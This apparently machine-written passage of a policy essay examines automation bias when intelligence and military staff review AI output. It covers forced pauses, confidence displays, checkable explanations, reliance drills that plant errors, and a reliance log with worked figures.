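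Giving each reviewer a veto increases neglect. If two reviewers can each block an output, and each independently rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs, together they will reject nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.95²). A headquarters could reduce this by sending disagreements to a third person, though this would take longer. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that have improved reliance, but the evidence comes mostly from lay people.

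### Deciding first, and other forced pauses

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that make a person think before accepting an answer. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three measures on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 per cent of the time. In some designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. The three measures instead made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

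| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

All three kinds of pause reduced overreliance about equally. But people who had paused still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

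Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the pauses made people less accurate on the questions the AI got right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people answered about 72 per cent of the others correctly when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67 per cent when they had to pause. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded figures, but the pauses seem to have replaced some overreliance with neglect.

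Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so busy officers might look for ways around them. The pauses also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and its best substitute rose from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, it rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

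The result hasn't always held in medicine. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Professionals may also have less bias to correct. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find automation bias used online workers with no stake in the answer.

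Pauses also take time. A 30-second wait for each of 5,000 daily outputs adds up to about 42 hours, or a third of the working time of ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts. A headquarters could reserve pauses for decisions it can't reverse, just as SYNTHComm requires approval only above a set threshold, and have the officer write down her own answer before she sees the software's.

### Showing the machine's confidence

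In principle, confidence figures can reduce both overreliance and neglect by helping people judge when to rely on the machine. Suppose software makes 1,000 identifications, 800 with 95 per cent confidence and 200 with 60 per cent, and both figures are accurate. The software alone would be right 880 times. An analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups would be right 800 times. If she accepts the 800 confident answers and decides the other 200 herself, together they would be right 760 + 160 = 920 times.

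This depends on the figures being accurate. If the answers marked 95 per cent are right only 75 per cent of the time, the same rule gives 600 + 160 = 760 correct answers, fewer than she would have reached without the software. An agency should therefore check how often answers at each displayed figure are right before showing the figures to anyone. This is harder for language models because researchers still have trouble computing the models' uncertainty reliably, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

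Experiments on showing people an AI's uncertainty have given mixed results, even with simple tasks. Buçinca and colleagues tested one design that showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, though the effect depended on the wording.

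People also interpret the same number differently. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) gives the example of software that is "90% confident". An airport screener might search a bag by hand if that is the software's confidence that the bag is safe, because a missed bomb would be catastrophic. A clinician might find the same figure implausibly high for a diagnosis. An officer needs to know what the number refers to and what her commander expects her to do at each level of confidence.

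### Explanations that people can check

Designers add explanations so that people can spot flawed reasoning, but an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The Small Wars Journal essay cites substantial evidence that making AI more transparent can raise users' trust without improving their decisions. In the meals experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion and its explanation answered correctly only 8 per cent of the time.

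Explanations seem to help when they save the person checking the AI's answer enough work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites research in which users checked and corrected an AI's data analysis better when the software broke the task into steps and assumptions they could edit.

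If a translated intercept linked to the original sentence, a linguist could check a doubtful word in seconds. A paragraph on why the translation is plausible would give her more to read but nothing to compare the translation with. At Minab, software could have accurately explained that it recommended the site because a database listed it as a military facility, but that explanation would have repeated the database's error. Showing the date of the entry beside a recent satellite image would have given officers a way to find the error.

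Explanations can also cause neglect. Raees and Papangelis note that a system may give a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and an analyst who notices the fault may reject the answer too. So a service that tests explanations should include some of these cases.

### Reliance drills

Few of these experiments used officers or analysts, so an agency needs a way to test measures on its own staff. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly plant errors in an AI's output and see whether people catch them. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. A drill has five steps:

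1. Investigators choose an error that is significant but not obvious, and that the person would have avoided working alone.
2. They assess the risks and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a training exercise.
3. They alter the output, by hand or by instructing the model to mislead, and record whether the person reports the error.
4. They look for harm the drill may have caused, correct it and explain the exercise to the participants.
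5. They respond to failures, starting with a warning and moving on to a course if someone keeps failing. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change its procedures or stop using the software.

The condition in the first step is important. If an analyst couldn't have translated a sentence herself, missing a planted mistranslation shows that she needed help, not that she relied too much on the software.

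A drill during real work shows how people behave when they don't expect a test, but someone may act on the false information. The report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship began with one wrong answer from a chatbot, and a planted error could spread the same way. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies and letting staff suspend them. In their medical example, software plants an error in about one in 1,000 draft emails to patients and stops doctors from sending those drafts during the drill. An intelligence service could similarly stop a draft with a planted error from leaving an analyst's computer, but she might still mention the false information to a colleague on the phone.

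For military command, one proposal would confine drills to training. Over long sessions, operators would check an AI's threat reports against other data. The reports would contain errors ranging from slightly overstating a harmless signal to mistakes that could kill people. The proposal rules out drills in real nuclear command.

Training drills have a weakness too, because planting enough errors to get a useful result can make people unusually alert. An officer who reviews 50 outputs a day would meet a one-in-1,000 error about once every 20 working days. If investigators give her 20 errors in an afternoon, she will soon expect them. Even 20 errors are too few to measure her detection rate precisely. If she catches 16, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so pooling the results for a whole unit makes more sense than ranking its members.

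It's also unclear whether drills change how people behave afterwards. Hunter and colleagues outlined a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but did not run it. They warn that drills could make staff anxious, too sceptical of the software or inclined to use unmonitored AI tools instead.

### Planting correct but surprising outputs

An officer who rejected every AI output would pass any drill that contained only errors. Hunter and colleagues accept that neglect matters as well and say that investigators could in theory test for it. One way would be to plant outputs that are correct but surprising. For example, investigators could use an old satellite image of a missile launcher hidden beside a hospital, where analysts wouldn't expect one, if later evidence had confirmed the find. The image has to contain enough evidence for a careful analyst to accept the output, or rejecting it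 would be reasonable.

Such a drill also needs surprising outputs that are wrong, so that staff don't learn to accept anything odd. Suppose an analyst reviews ten outputs of each kind:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Surprising | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

An analyst accepts 11 of 20 correct AI outputs and 11 of 20 wrong ones because she judges them by how familiar they seem. A general warning about automation bias might make her reject more of the wrong outputs that seem familiar, but it would not help her accept the eight correct ones she dismissed because they were surprising.

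An old image that was correct when taken could mislead someone who mistook it for current intelligence, so this drill belongs in training too. In real work, a service can test for neglect without planting anything if it records which outputs its staff reject and later checks whether those outputs were correct.

### A reliance log

To tell whether the software corrects or misleads analysts, the service needs to log four things for each case: the analyst's first answer, the software's output, the analyst's final answer and the truth. For example, an analyst might first label a vehicle a decoy, then change her answer to launcher after the software labels it a launcher. If a later image confirms that it is a launcher, the software corrected her, but if the image shows a decoy, the software misled her.

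Comparing the first three entries with the truth gives eight possible patterns, which Raees and Papangelis set out in their review. Here they are with invented counts for 100 vehicles:

| First answer | Machine's output | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
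| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 |

The log yields these rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Machine outputs that were right | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Final answers that were right | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| Overreliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Neglect (right outputs rejected) | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
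| Wrong first answers corrected after a right output | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Right first answers kept despite a wrong output | 8 of 14 | 57% |

Researchers call the last two *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. Unlike the overreliance rate, these measures show how the software changed the analyst's decisions. In six of the 12 cases of overreliance, she had made the same mistake before she saw the output, and in the other six, the output led her to make it.

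The service can use the log to compare remedies. Suppose it introduces a 30-second wait, and over another 100 similar cases the software misleads the analyst three times instead of six but corrects her ten times instead of 15. Overreliance falls from 60 to 45 per cent, while neglect rises from 12.5 to about 19 per cent. She gets 76 cases right, two fewer than before. The wait is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It probably does for a recommendation to strike, but probably not for a missile warning.

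Keeping the log also affects how analysts work, because writing down a first answer forces them to pause. A service that wants to know how they normally behave could therefore log a random sample of cases. Analysts must not see the system's output before they enter their first answer, or some will copy it. To catch omissions, the log has to record "nothing found" as an output whenever the system flags nothing, and someone has to check a sample of those cases. A draft from a language model may be partly right, so the log needs a separate entry for each important claim.
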